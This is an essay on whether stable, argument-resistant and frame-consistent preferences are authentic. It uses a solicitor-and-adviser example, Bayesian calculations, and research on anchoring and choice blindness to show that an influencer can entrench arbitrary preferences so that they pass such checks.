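# Stability and Consistency as Signs of an Authentic Preference, and How an Influencer Can Produce Them

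## The three checks and how an entrenched preference passes them

An authentic preference is a person's own in the sense that gives other people reason to respect it. A preference is a disposition to favour one option over another, such as surgery over waiting or a flat over a house. Doctors, solicitors, carers and designers of software that adapts to its users sometimes need to know whether a preference is authentic, because people can come to want things through pressure, habit or someone else's design. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, Colburn (2015) defines authentic preferences as the ones whose satisfaction makes a person's life go better. A wish for orange juice normally qualifies, while a hypnotically implanted desire to behave like a chicken does not. This definition does not explain what makes one desire authentic and the other not, and philosophers disagree about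 the answer.

Nobody can observe authenticity directly, so people who have to judge it check whether the preference lasts, survives argument, and stays the same however they phrase the question. But someone with enough access to a person may be able to produce all three features on purpose.

Suppose Ruth, a widow of 74, wants to sell her house and buy a flat in a retirement village. An adviser who works for the village's owner has visited her every week since the spring. Before drawing up the contract, Ruth's solicitor wants to be sure that the wish is Ruth's own. The solicitor waits six weeks and asks again. This checks temporal stability, and the preference passes if it is still the same. She then argues against the move, pointing out that the service charge rises every year, that such flats are hard to sell and that Ruth's friends all live near the house. This checks resistance to counter-argument,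 and the preference passes if it survives these objections. Finally, she describes one clause of the contract in two ways, telling Ruth first that she would get back 70 per cent of the price on leaving, and on another day that she would lose 30 per cent of it. This checks cross-framing consistency, and the preference passes if it stays the same when the same options are described differently. A consistency test is any check that infers authenticity from one or more of these features.

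Ruth gives the same answer every time. The solicitor has not looked into what the adviser did on his visits, and her conclusion should depend on it. He may have just left a brochure. Or he may have gone over every likely objection until Ruth had a reply to it, and encouraged her to tell her family and give notice to her gardener. In the second case, he is an influencer, meaning any person, institution or AI system that can change what someone prefers and may gain from doing so. He also entrenched Ruth's wish, meaning he made it harder to change, whether or not he had planted it himself.

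### Stability over time

One reason to ask a question twice is that people often change their answers. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of a survey that had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The questions measured political attitudes, which are not quite preferences between options. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did, which suggests that most of the changes were not real changes of mind. If people had been revising their views step by step, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor.

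Converse proposed that the public divides on such questions into a core with fixed opinions and a remainder who answer as if at random. This model fitted the data almost perfectly on one question, whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, and fewer than one person in five belonged to the core. It fitted the other questions less well, and for those Converse allowed for a small third group who were really changing their minds. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, quote his conclusion that large parts of the electorate "simply do not have meaningful beliefs" even on issues over which politicians have fought for years. If that is right, a second interview is useful because it removes people whose first answer reflected little real opinion.

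The same data show a limit of the check. A person who answers a two-sided question by tossing a coin will give the same answer in three interviews one time in four, and Converse pointed out that nobody can distinguish such a person from someone with a real opinion by the answers alone. He could at least estimate how many people in the stable group were answering at random, because the probability of repeating an answer by chance is known. An assessor has no comparable way to estimate how many preferences an influencer has made stable. The most stable item in the survey was party loyalty, which was steadier than opinions on any of the policies that a party supposedly exists to pursue. Stability in this case went with attachment to a group, and an interviewer could infer little from it about whether the person had reasons.

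Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people's true attitudes are overwhelmingly stable and that vague questions make them look unstable. Zaller and Feldman accept neither explanation as it stands. They used a 1987 pilot study that interviewed 457 people about three policy questions in May and 360 of them again in June, asking them to say what came to mind. Roughly 40 per cent made conflicting remarks within a single interview, and about two-thirds did across the two. People's answers changed less than usual, which Zaller and Feldman attribute to the short gap between interviews and to the request that people talk their ideas through. They interpret the results to mean that people hold a mixture of considerations and that an answer mostly reflects whichever one dominates when the question is asked, though they call the evidence for the second claim inconclusive.

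If Zaller and Feldman are right, a person can waver under the solicitor's questions and still have views of her own. They take an example from the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild's interviews, in which a man could not decide about guaranteed incomes because he cared about equality and also resented people who refuse to work. He would fail a stability check because of convictions he really held. On their account, an influencer could also produce a stable answer without supplying a new opinion, by making the same consideration come to mind each time the person is asked.

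The philosophy of action offers another, more positive reason to value stability. Michael Bratman holds that human beings are planning agents, and his *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from the observation that people form plans and policies that organise what they do over time. *Structures of Agency*, a review of Bratman's collected essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains how this bears on whether a preference is a person's own. Some policies, which Bratman calls self-governing policies, concern how much weight to give particular considerations when deciding. An intention about next year refers forward to the same person who will carry it out, and such intentions link the earlier and later self in a way that passing desires do not. Bratman concludes that when a self-governing policy controls a desire, the person is in control. On this view,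 a lasting policy has a better claim than a passing mood to represent what a person wants.

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, illustrates the point with Sartre's example of a young man torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He decides to stay, then changes his mind and decides to fight. He thinks the two values cannot be compared, so each decision fits something he cares about and is self-governed when he makes it. Yet switching breaks the continuity of his plans, and Bratman says that he governs himself less over time than if he had kept to the first decision. Bratman adds two qualifications that weaken any direct inference that a lasting preference is authentic. A person who keeps to a plan after finding conclusive reason to change it is stubborn rather than self-governing. And Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast, successfully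 manages his conduct over time but does not govern himself while the sirens sing. Bratman therefore gives credit to stability only where the person is also self-governing at each moment along the way, which asking Ruth again after six weeks does not establish.

### Resistance to counter-argument

Arguing with someone tests a preference on the assumption that a rooted one will hold and a whim will give way. Laura Waddell Ekstrom's *A coherence theory of autonomy* (1993) explains what the roots might be. It belongs to a family of accounts on which a person acts autonomously when the action fits a coherent self. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Ekstrom uses "preference" more narrowly than usual, to mean a desire that the person has reflected on and holds to be good. On this account, a self consists of such preferences, the beliefs that the person has endorsed,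 and the ability to reshape them. The true or central self is the part of this set whose members cohere with one another.

*Perpetual Openness* (Evanston, 2023) sets out Ekstrom's three reasons for giving the coherent part this privilege. Attitudes that cohere last a long time, partly because they support each other. They are also the ones a person is most willing to defend, and a person who acts on them acts without inner conflict. The first reason links coherence to the stability check, and the second to the check by argument. Suppose that Ruth's wish to move fits with her dislike of the stairs, her worry about the roof and her wish for company in the evenings. An objection about service charges would weaken only one part of her case for moving. If she had taken the idea from a magazine the week before, the same objection might be enough to make her drop it.

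But passing this check shows only that the preference survived the objection. Ruth may have considered the objection and found it weak, or she may never have considered it. Several theories of autonomy treat these two histories very differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* describes accounts in which people govern themselves by being able to reason about their own motives and adjust them. These accounts often require that a person be able to change her mind when she finds good reason to. Their supporters see a preference that no argument could change as a worrying sign. So passing this check can point towards authenticity or away from it, depending on whether a better argument would have changed Ruth's mind, and the solicitor has tried only the arguments she thought of.

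### Consistency across framings

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman supplied the classic reason for varying the description. In a well-known experiment they asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the description said how many people each programme would save, most chose the one that would save 200 for certain over a gamble with the same expected result. When it said how many would die, most chose the gamble, although the certain option, in which 400 die, was the same option as before. Equivalent descriptions reversed the majority choice. (People met these as hypothetical problems on paper, with no lives at stake.)

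If an answer flips in this way, it is hard to say which option the person favours, because whoever chose the wording determined the answer. Answers to opinion surveys can also depend on wording and context. Zaller and Feldman, summarising earlier research, write that a respondent who favours a policy in one interview has an excellent chance of opposing it when the question comes in a different context or a slightly altered form. Not all of these versions are strictly equivalent, since a changed context can bring new considerations to mind. Ruth's clause is a stricter test because getting back 70 per cent and losing 30 per cent are the same outcome.

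The framing check works well against an influencer who relies on the wording of the question, but much less well against one who finished influencing the person weeks earlier. If Ruth has settled on a stock reply, that she is going and there is no more to discuss, she will give it under either description of the clause. Similarly, waiting six weeks exposes an influence that fades once the influencer is gone, but not one that persists.

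### Consistency as a sign and consistency as an ingredient

So far consistency has served as evidence of something else. Some philosophers give it a larger role, for a reason that goes back to Harry Frankfurt, whose work in the 1970s, along with Gerald Dworkin's, began the present debate on personal autonomy. Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as a desire to smoke, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. A reluctant smoker wants a cigarette but also wants not to be moved by that desire. On Frankfurt's early view, an action is a person's own when she has a second-order desire to be moved by the first-order desire behind it. The content of the desire does not matter. *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics* counts this neutrality as an attraction of such accounts, since they do not require people to want any particular thing. Gary Watson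 objected in 1975 that second-order desires are still only desires, so bringing them into an inner conflict just adds more competing desires. Frankfurt later answered that the series of higher-order desires can stop when the person is wholehearted, which in the version Evanston describes means that she is satisfied with her will as it stands and has no inclination to change it. A desire then gets its authority from fitting into an undivided whole, which brings Frankfurt close to Ekstrom.

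There are two ways to understand a consistency test. On the evidential reading, consistency is a sign that a preference is authentic, but it can mislead. On the constitutive reading, consistency, or the coherence behind it, is part of what makes a preference authentic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the strict form of the constitutive reading holds that the origin of a person's higher-order attitudes is irrelevant to whether she is autonomous. She need not have done anything to acquire them, and they need not be especially rational or well informed. On this view, an addict who has no objection to her addiction governs herself when she takes the drug.

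The charge that an influencer has gamed the test means something different on each reading. On the evidential reading, the adviser games the test if he makes a preference that is not Ruth's own look like one that is, and the solicitor who approves it makes a mistake of fact. On the strict constitutive reading, there may be no mistake. Once the adviser has worked the wish into Ruth's other attitudes so thoroughly that it coheres with them and she is content to have it, the wish is authentic, and the solicitor who approves it is right.

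That result protects the check from error but undermines its purpose. The solicitor's questions were meant to stop the adviser from profiting from a wish he had manufactured, but on the strict reading he may profit from it if he is thorough. If he stops halfway, the wish wavers under questioning and the sale falls through, whereas if he finishes, the wish passes the check. The rule therefore rewards deeper influence over lighter influence, which is the reverse of what a safeguard should do. A defender of the constitutive reading can reply that the adviser wronged Ruth even though the preference is hers, since he may have deceived her or abused her trust. That seems correct, but the protection then comes from a rule about the adviser's conduct, and testing Ruth's preference adds nothing to it.

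Many people find the strict reading hard to accept for this reason. Evanston describes a woman who was brought up to believe that men and women find fulfilment in different roles, and who has lived happily on those terms. Her beliefs, values and desires agree with each other, and her happiness confirms them. Evanston denies that this makes her fully autonomous, because she accepted the self that others taught her to have, and suggests that some inner conflict might have served her better by prompting questions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar objection to Frankfurt: a hypnotist could have tampered with the second-order desires themselves, and his theory would treat them no differently. Historical accounts, which hold that authenticity depends on how a preference came about, grew out of this objection.

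Frankfurt says that a person is satisfied only when the inner balance is "not contrived or imposed". A calm that the adviser has produced in Ruth could still qualify under his explanation of that phrase, although the word "imposed" might seem to exclude it. In the passage that Evanston quotes, Frankfurt explains the phrase as a condition that is settled apart from any effort by the person himself to make it so, and the adviser's patient work is not Ruth's effort.

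Even a convinced defender of the constitutive reading has some use for the evidential one. Ekstrom and Frankfurt care about the order among a person's attitudes, which the solicitor does not see. She only hears Ruth give the same answer on several occasions. Ruth could have memorized that answer while remaining deeply divided about the move, in which case the adviser has gamed the check in the ordinary sense on either reading. On a more moderate view, coherence is necessary for authenticity but not sufficient, so a pass is again at most evidence about whatever else authenticity requires. These points apply to practical proposals such as Grill's. *Respect for what?* argues that respecting a person's will means respecting both her choices and her preferences, with some priority for preferences that are informed and coherent. The requirement that a preference be informed remains useful, because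 entrenchment does not make a preference informed. But the priority for coherence gives extra weight to a property that an influencer may be able to supply.

### The argument against relying on the checks

On the evidential reading, the case against consistency tests runs as follows.

1. A pass on a consistency test supports authenticity only to the extent that authentic preferences pass more often than inauthentic ones.
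2. An influencer can entrench a preference, and an entrenched preference tends to pass all three checks.
3. Entrenchment does not by itself make a preference authentic.
4. For influencers who stand to gain, entrenchment is cheap enough to be worth doing, so that entrenched preferences make up a sizeable share of the inauthentic preferences that an assessor meets.
5. Where such influencers are at work, then, inauthentic preferences pass nearly as often as authentic ones, or more often.
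6. In those settings a pass therefore supports authenticity only weakly, or even counts against it.

The argument applies only to preferences that someone else has a motive to fix in place, which are also the ones people tend to want checked. Nobody stands to gain much from how Ruth takes her tea, so if she has taken it without milk for forty years, the natural inference is still that she likes it that way. The argument also does not show that a steady preference is usually planted. How much evidence passing the checks provides depends on numbers, and a small calculation shows how.

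The likelihood ratio is the probability of a given test result if the preference is authentic, divided by its probability if the preference is not. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of authenticity after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The figures that follow are invented to show how this works.

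Suppose that half of the preferences the solicitor sees are authentic. Authentic preferences pass a given check with probability 0.8, since people sometimes waver even about preferences that are their own. The rest are casually induced, by a brochure or a persuasive neighbour, and pass with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.3, or about 2.67. Out of a hundred preferences, 40 of the 50 authentic ones and 15 of the 50 induced ones pass, so passing the check raises the probability that a preference is authentic from 50 to 73 per cent.

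If influencers entrench all of the inauthentic preferences, so that these pass with probability 0.95, the ratio falls to 0.84. On average, 40 authentic preferences and 47.5 entrenched ones pass, so a pass lowers the chance of authenticity from 50 to 46 per cent. Only 2.5 entrenched preferences fail, compared with 10 authentic ones, so failing becomes the better sign of authenticity, with an 80 per cent chance that a preference that fails is authentic. An assessor who still treats failure as disqualifying would mostly turn away people who are in honest doubt.

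Running more checks can make the solicitor overconfident if entrenched preferences tend to pass all of them together. Suppose she assumes that inauthentic preferences pass each check with probability 0.3 and that the three checks are independent. She cubes the single-check ratio of 2.67 to get about 19, and concludes after three passes that the preference is authentic with 95 per cent probability. But suppose entrenchment makes a preference pass all three checks together with probability 0.95. An authentic preference passes each check independently with probability 0.8, so it passes all three with probability 0.512. The ratio is then 0.54, and the correct probability that the preference is authentic is 35 per cent. Each extra check gives authentic preferences another chance to fail but hardly affects how often entrenched ones pass. If authentic preferences also passed or failed all three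 checks together, passing with probability 0.8, the answer would be 46 per cent again, and the second and third checks would add nothing.

In reality some inauthentic preferences will be casual and others entrenched. The table keeps the same invented pass rates and varies the mixture.

| Share of inauthentic preferences that are entrenched | Chance of authenticity after passing one check | Chance of authenticity after passing all three |
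|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 95% |
| One in ten | 69% | 81% |
| One in four | 63% | 67% |
| One in two | 56% | 51% |
| All | 46% | 35% |

When one in four inauthentic preferences is entrenched, the two additional checks raise the figure by only about four points, and when half are entrenched, they lower it. The first rows also show that the checks remove most of the casual cases but keep those in which an influencer took trouble. When only one inauthentic preference in ten is entrenched, about four in five of the inauthentic ones that pass all three checks are entrenched.

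The mistake of treating the checks as independent matters in these middle rows. Suppose that one in four is entrenched and that the solicitor knows the correct average pass rate for inauthentic preferences on each check, which is 0.46. If she still treats the three checks as independent, she will put the chance of authenticity after three passes at 84 per cent, when it is actually 67 per cent. She needs to know whether the checks err on the same people, as well as how often each one errs.

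### What the argument needs from evidence

Premise 1 is a matter of probability, and the two readings of consistency differ on premise 3. Premises 2 and 4 are empirical. They require evidence that entrenchment is possible, meaning that an outside party can take a weak or absent preference and make it last. Since many studies measure beliefs or attitudes, the evidence must also cover preferences or something close enough to them.

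The row that applies in the table depends on how much effort it takes to entrench a preference. Ruth's adviser spent an afternoon a week on it for months. If it always took that long, few preferences would be worth entrenching, and the three checks would keep most of their value. A method that took minutes, or a computer program that did the adviser's work for very many people at once, would move the solicitor towards the lower rows, where the checks are less useful.

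The figure of 35 per cent assumes that whatever makes a preference last also helps it withstand argument and stay the same under rewording. This assumption may be the easiest to take for granted, and it could be false. Suppose that entrenched preferences pass the first two checks together with probability 0.95 but pass the third with probability 0.3, no better than casual ones. They then pass all three only 28.5 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio rises to 1.8, and three passes put the chance of authenticity at 64 per cent. If entrenchment does not help with even one check, the three together regain much of their value, so evidence that a preference has become stable over time is no substitute for evidence about the other two checks.

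## Experiments in which an arbitrary preference becomes consistent

Arguing against the checks requires examples of preferences that come from outside a person and then look settled. These are hard to find in ordinary life because usually nobody recorded what the person wanted beforehand. In an experiment, researchers know which part of an answer came from outside because they put it there. Two groups of experiments come close to providing the examples. In one, people adopt an arbitrary price for something and then answer further questions in a sensible order around it. In the other, researchers lead people to believe they gave a political answer they never gave, and some of them still hold that view a week later.

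### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

A price expresses a preference. Someone who would pay at most $20 for a bottle of wine prefers the bottle to any smaller sum, and prefers any larger sum to the bottle.

An irrelevant number can pull people's estimates towards it, and psychologists call such a number an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the result. They then asked them to estimate the number, and people who had seen a high number on the wheel gave higher estimates.

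Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested how anchors affect the value people place on things for themselves. In their first experiment, 55 MBA students looked at six products with an average retail price of about $70. The students turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then they stated the most they would pay. A random draw decided which of the two answers counted, and either could lead to a real purchase.

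Students whose digits were above the median offered 57 to 107 per cent more than the others, depending on the product. The table gives the average maximum price for four of the products, with the students divided into fifths by their digits.

| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
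| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

The price of each object at least triples from the top row to the bottom, though unevenly, since each fifth contains only about eleven people. Within each row, however, the keyboard is priced higher than the trackball, and the rare wine higher than the average one. More than 95 per cent of the individual students put these pairs in that order.

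The students may not have known what a trackball costs in the shops, so the later experiments used an experience that had no shop price and that people could sample before they valued it. In the second experiment, 132 people at MIT, most of them students, listened to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. The experimenters asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked another whether they would do so for 50 cents, and asked a third neither question. Everyone then stated, nine times, the smallest payment they would accept for hearing 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the sound. Each time, a computer drew a random price. If it was higher than the person's minimum, the person heard the sound and received the computer's price. Otherwise nothing happened. Under this rule, nobody gains by overstating or understating their true minimum.

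The group with the 50-cent anchor asked for 59.6 cents on average, the group with the 10-cent anchor for 39.8 cents, and the group without an anchor for 43.9 cents. Participants also asked for more when the sound was longer, averaging about 28, 49 and 66 cents for the three durations. After nine rounds, the groups' averages had not moved closer together. In a third experiment, with 90 students, the sounds were ten times as long and the anchor came from three digits of each student's social security number. Students with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average, and students with low numbers for $3.55.

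Ariely and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Say a woman whose digits are 25 would find anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the average wine and anything from $10 to $50 for the rare one. When she is asked whether she would buy the average bottle at $25, either answer would fit her range, but she has to choose and says yes. This largely arbitrary answer then serves as a precedent. If the average wine is worth at least $25 to her, the rare one must be worth more, and the prices she names afterwards follow sensibly from her first answer.

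If this is right, the first anchor should matter more than later ones. In a fifth experiment, 44 students heard three different but similarly unpleasant sounds. Half were given anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and the other half got them in reverse. By the third sound, everyone had seen all three numbers. People who had started at 10 cents and just seen 90 asked for only 45 cents, while people who had started at 90 cents and just seen 10 asked for 63. The order should not have mattered if people were treating the anchors as information, so the difference suggests that their first answer gave them some protection against later influence. However, the sample was small, and the protection had to last only a few minutes.

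### Why comparing a person's own answers misses the anchor

Suppose that a person's price for a sound lasting *d* seconds is *a* × *f*(*d*), where *f*(*d*) describes how much worse a longer sound is and *a* is the person's general price level, which the anchor raises or lowers. If an assessor divides the person's price for 60 seconds by their price for 10 seconds, *a* cancels out, leaving *f*(60)/*f*(10). This consistency test therefore cannot detect whether the anchor has raised or lowered the person's prices. In the second experiment, these ratios did not differ significantly among the three groups. Asking the same question again does not help, because *a* stays the same.

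Any test that compares a person's answers only with one another will therefore miss the anchor's effect. The experimenters found it by comparing groups with different anchors. They assigned the anchors at random, or took them from digits that have nothing to do with anyone's taste in wine, so the groups should have given about the same prices on average if the anchors had no effect. Students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered about $56 for the keyboard on average, but nobody can tell how much of any one student's offer came from her digits. Ruth's solicitor has even less evidence, because she can't compare Ruth with a group of similar clients who never met the adviser.

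Economists already had reason to be careful about inferring preferences from orderly behaviour. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that consumers who picked at random among the things they could afford would still, as a group, buy less of whatever became more expensive. Ariely and colleagues add that a person who remembered all her earlier choices and cared about not contradicting them would choose consistently even if her first choice was arbitrary, so her consistency would be evidence of a good memory rather than of an authentic preference.

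Their fourth experiment suggests what an influencer might gain. After a question that mentioned either 10 cents or $1, 53 students in groups of six to eight bid against each other to be paid for listening to a sound. The three lowest bidders heard the sound and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid, which averaged 59 cents per sound in the groups with the high anchor and 8 cents in the groups with the low one. A buyer who could choose the opening question would have paid about a seventh as much for the same listening time. Competition did not remove this difference. Bids within each group converged over the nine rounds, but towards a level that depended on the group's anchor. Someone who compared a bidder's price with others in her group would have found agreement that seemed to confirm the price was an authentic preference.

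The anchor did not affect every judgment about the sound. After the third experiment, the students ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or finding that the milk has gone off, and the anchor made no difference to the ranking. At the end of the fifth experiment, students chose between hearing the sound and having a finger squeezed in a vise, and again the anchor had no detectable effect. Anchors can still affect choices that don't involve money. In the sixth experiment, 59 people traded seconds of the sound against drinks of vinegar mixed with Gatorade, and those whose opening question mentioned three minutes would put up with about twice as much of the sound as those whose question mentioned one minute (162 seconds against 82). Ariely and colleagues conclude that the consistency people draw from their own choices may be narrow. An assessor could in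 principle use this to detect influence. If a student demands more for the sound than for missing her bus, but ranks missing the bus as worse, something has disturbed one of her answers. To find such a conflict, the assessor has to look outside the area that the influencer worked on, and has to assume that the price for missing the bus has no anchor of its own.

### How much of the anchoring effect survives replication

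Later studies have mostly found a smaller effect, which suggests that someone could set less of a preference in this way. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the second experiment as closely as they could with 116 students in Bologna. Students with the 50-cent anchor asked for 25.2 euro cents on average, 29 per cent more than the 19.6 asked for by those with the 10-cent anchor. In the original experiment, the difference was 50 per cent.

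They also report Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. It was 0.26 in Bologna, and they reconstruct a value of about 0.94 for the original study. The confidence interval in Bologna ran from −0.19 to 0.71, so the data are compatible with no effect. The result also depends on how extreme answers are treated. Maniadis and colleagues lowered every demand above 100 cents to 101, as the original study did. Without that step, the two averages are nearly identical, at 27.8 and 27.9 cents.

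They do not claim to have refuted the original. They ran only one small experiment, the two confidence intervals probably overlap, and the original data are lost, so nobody can re-analyse them. Taking other studies into account, they conclude that anchors affect valuations, but that the size of the effect in economically relevant settings is still an open question.

For ordinary products, the evidence is better, though mixed. Bergman and colleagues (2010) found the anchoring effect for five of six products among Swedish undergraduates, while Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found it for none of six among American students. The studies differed in several ways, including where the anchor came from and whether people thought they were in a lesson or an experiment. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) varied these features in two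 new experiments with 116 and 82 students. The effect appeared in both, and none of the variations made a significant difference to it.

A third experiment, with 216 students, tested whether experience with buying a product makes people less influenced by a random number. Half of the students first recalled what they had paid for the same or similar products. The number on a randomly drawn card influenced these students about as much as the others.

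Yoon and colleagues estimate an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the price people offer, across 30 product valuations from five studies, including the original. In the original experiment, the six correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 and averaged 0.39. The new estimate is about two-thirds of that average, so the anchor accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in prices instead of 15. Each extra dollar in the anchor added about 23 cents to the offer. Raising the anchor from $25 to $75 would then add about $11.50, which is a large increase only for inexpensive items such as a box of chocolates.

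Two further findings limit what an influencer could do with this method. The effect was stronger when the anchors spanned prices that people already found plausible, so an absurd number influences people less than a reasonable one. Yoon and colleagues also note that field experiments with real payments have found weak effects or none.

### False feedback about one's own political answers

None of the anchoring experiments measured anything after the session ended, whereas the solicitor's first step was to ask again later. Researchers studying choice blindness have followed people for longer. In the original experiment, published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes showed them the rejected face as if they had chosen it. People often failed to notice the switch and went on to explain why they preferred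 that face. Psychologists call it confabulation when a person sincerely gives reasons for a choice she did not make.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, used the same trick on answers to a political survey. The survey measured attitudes, though many of its statements proposed a policy, such as returning Swedish schools to state control. In the first experiment, 140 people recruited on the Lund University campus rated their agreement with twelve statements from 0 to 100 on a tablet. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had secretly moved two of the four across the midpoint, so that someone who had agreed now appeared to have disagreed. All participants read out where their mark was and what it meant, and half also explained why they held that view. Anyone could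 correct an answer by pressing a button. Participants rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week, and only then learned of the deception. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answers that people corrected | 48% | 50% |
| Accepted answers on the new side minutes later | 73% | 67% |
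| Accepted answers on the new side a week later | 41% | 47% |
| Unaltered answers on the other side a week later | 12% | 17% |

The rows about accepted answers need some care because people decided for themselves which alterations to accept. They were less confident about those answers to begin with, so those attitudes may have been easier to move. The fair comparison is between all altered answers and all unaltered ones, since chance alone decided which answers were altered. On that comparison, the false feedback moved attitudes by 12 or 13 points on the 100-point scale within minutes. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. Among accepted answers only, the shift after a week was about 10 points for people who had only read the answer aloud and 20 for those who had explained it.

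Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people infer their own attitudes partly from what they have said and done, just as they infer other people's. Participants who see a false record of themselves agreeing with a policy infer that they favour it. If they give equal weight to the record and to what remains of their earlier view, they should end up about halfway between the two, and the ratings taken within minutes fit this. This would be a reasonable response to misleading evidence. It would also allow whoever keeps the record of a person's past choices to influence her later ones.

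The table also allows a rough test of how the check by waiting would work for an assessor who first met these people at the second rating and asked them again a week later. In the first experiment, at most 56 per cent (41 out of 73) of the accepted answers that were on the new side at the second rating can still have been there a week later, while at least 86 per cent of the unaltered answers that were on their original side must have stayed. In the second experiment, the figures are at most 70 per cent and at least 80 per cent. So after one brief intervention with no follow-up, a planted answer often survived the week, but less often than an unaltered one. By the reasoning about likelihood ratios, a pass therefore still counted in favour of authenticity, though not by much.

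Some of the people who seemed to accept an altered answer may have noticed the change. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) point out that participants who notice a trick may be reluctant to mention it, and that people with little at stake may let a false outcome stand out of indifference. If this happened often, choice blindness would be rarer than the correction rates suggest. But it would not easily explain the later ratings, since a person who knew the mark was false had little reason to move her rating towards it on a paper form a week later, unless she wanted to appear consistent to the experimenter.

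Evidence from outside the group gives less support for persistence. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Taya and colleagues in which false feedback changed people's preferences among faces in the short term but had no effect a week later. The successful second experiment came from the same laboratory as the first. That laboratory also produced the work on real elections, including effects on voting intentions, that Strandberg collects in his 2020 doctoral dissertation, *The malleability of political attitudes*. The evidence for a one-week effect on political attitudes therefore comes largely from one research group.

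### Giving reasons and justifying oneself

If explaining an altered answer makes it last, a solicitor who asks Ruth for her reasons may be strengthening the wish she is trying to test. The evidence that explaining has this effect is suggestive. When people accepted an altered answer, those who had given reasons for it shifted about 10 points further within minutes than those who had only read it out, and most of that difference remained after a week. Across all altered answers, however, the extra shift was only about 3 points and was not statistically significant in either experiment. People asked for reasons also corrected somewhat more of the alterations, 53 per cent against 44 in the first experiment and 56 against 46 in the second. That difference was not significant either, but if it is real, explaining an answer helps some people notice the error, and those who still accept it may be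 the ones with the weakest views. Their weaker views would then partly explain the larger shift.

In the second experiment, explanations lasted between 36 and 255 seconds, and people who talked longer about an accepted answer did not shift further. But when people corrected a false answer, those who had spent longer on it before correcting it shifted slightly towards it. The experimenters had the impression that these people often began to argue for the false position, then stopped and changed it back.

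Older research supports the idea that people persuade themselves by arguing. In a 1954 study described by Strandberg and colleagues, Janis and King had some participants argue aloud for a prediction, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. These participants came to believe the prediction more, and were more confident, than people who had not argued for it. People in such studies know that the position is not theirs, whereas those in the choice-blindness experiments think they are defending their own view, which is closer to Ruth's situation when she tells her family why she is moving.

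The best-known explanation of self-persuasion is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their attitudes. On this theory, someone who freely argues against her own view can reduce the discomfort by changing the view, whereas someone following instructions already has an excuse. People should therefore change their views more when they feel they had a choice. *A multilab replication of the induced compliance paradigm* tested this in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. Some wrote an essay against their own opinion after the researchers stressed that they were free to refuse, some wrote one with little choice, and others wrote on a neutral topic. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, writing against their own view did change students'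 attitudes, but those who had a choice changed no more than those who were told what to write.

This weakens one account of why arguing for something changes people, but the change itself still appeared in a far larger sample than the Lund ones. The result is also a problem for the checks. If freedom to refuse had been necessary, a solicitor could have asked whether anyone had pressed Ruth to defend the move, and worried less if the answer was yes. Without that requirement, the adviser might get the same effect simply by asking her to list the flat's advantages.

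Psychologists have also claimed that merely choosing something makes people like it more, even when they learn nothing about it by choosing. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) argue that the evidence for this has serious shortcomings. The case that self-justification stabilises preferences is therefore stronger where people have argued for a position than where they have only picked an option.

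### How deep the changes went

People in these experiments were easiest to influence where they were least sure of their views. In the second choice-blindness experiment, average initial confidence was 77 out of 100 for the answers people corrected and 58 for those they accepted. Participants who did better on a short test of careful reasoning also corrected more answers, but political involvement made no difference. In the product experiments, the anchor changed the price but not what people clearly knew, such as that they preferred the rare wine. The experiments are evidence that a weak or vague preference can take on an arbitrary value and then become fairly consistent. They do not show that anyone can replace a conviction central to a person's life, and Strandberg and colleagues mention research in which people's values changed only slowly, around major life events, or not at all.

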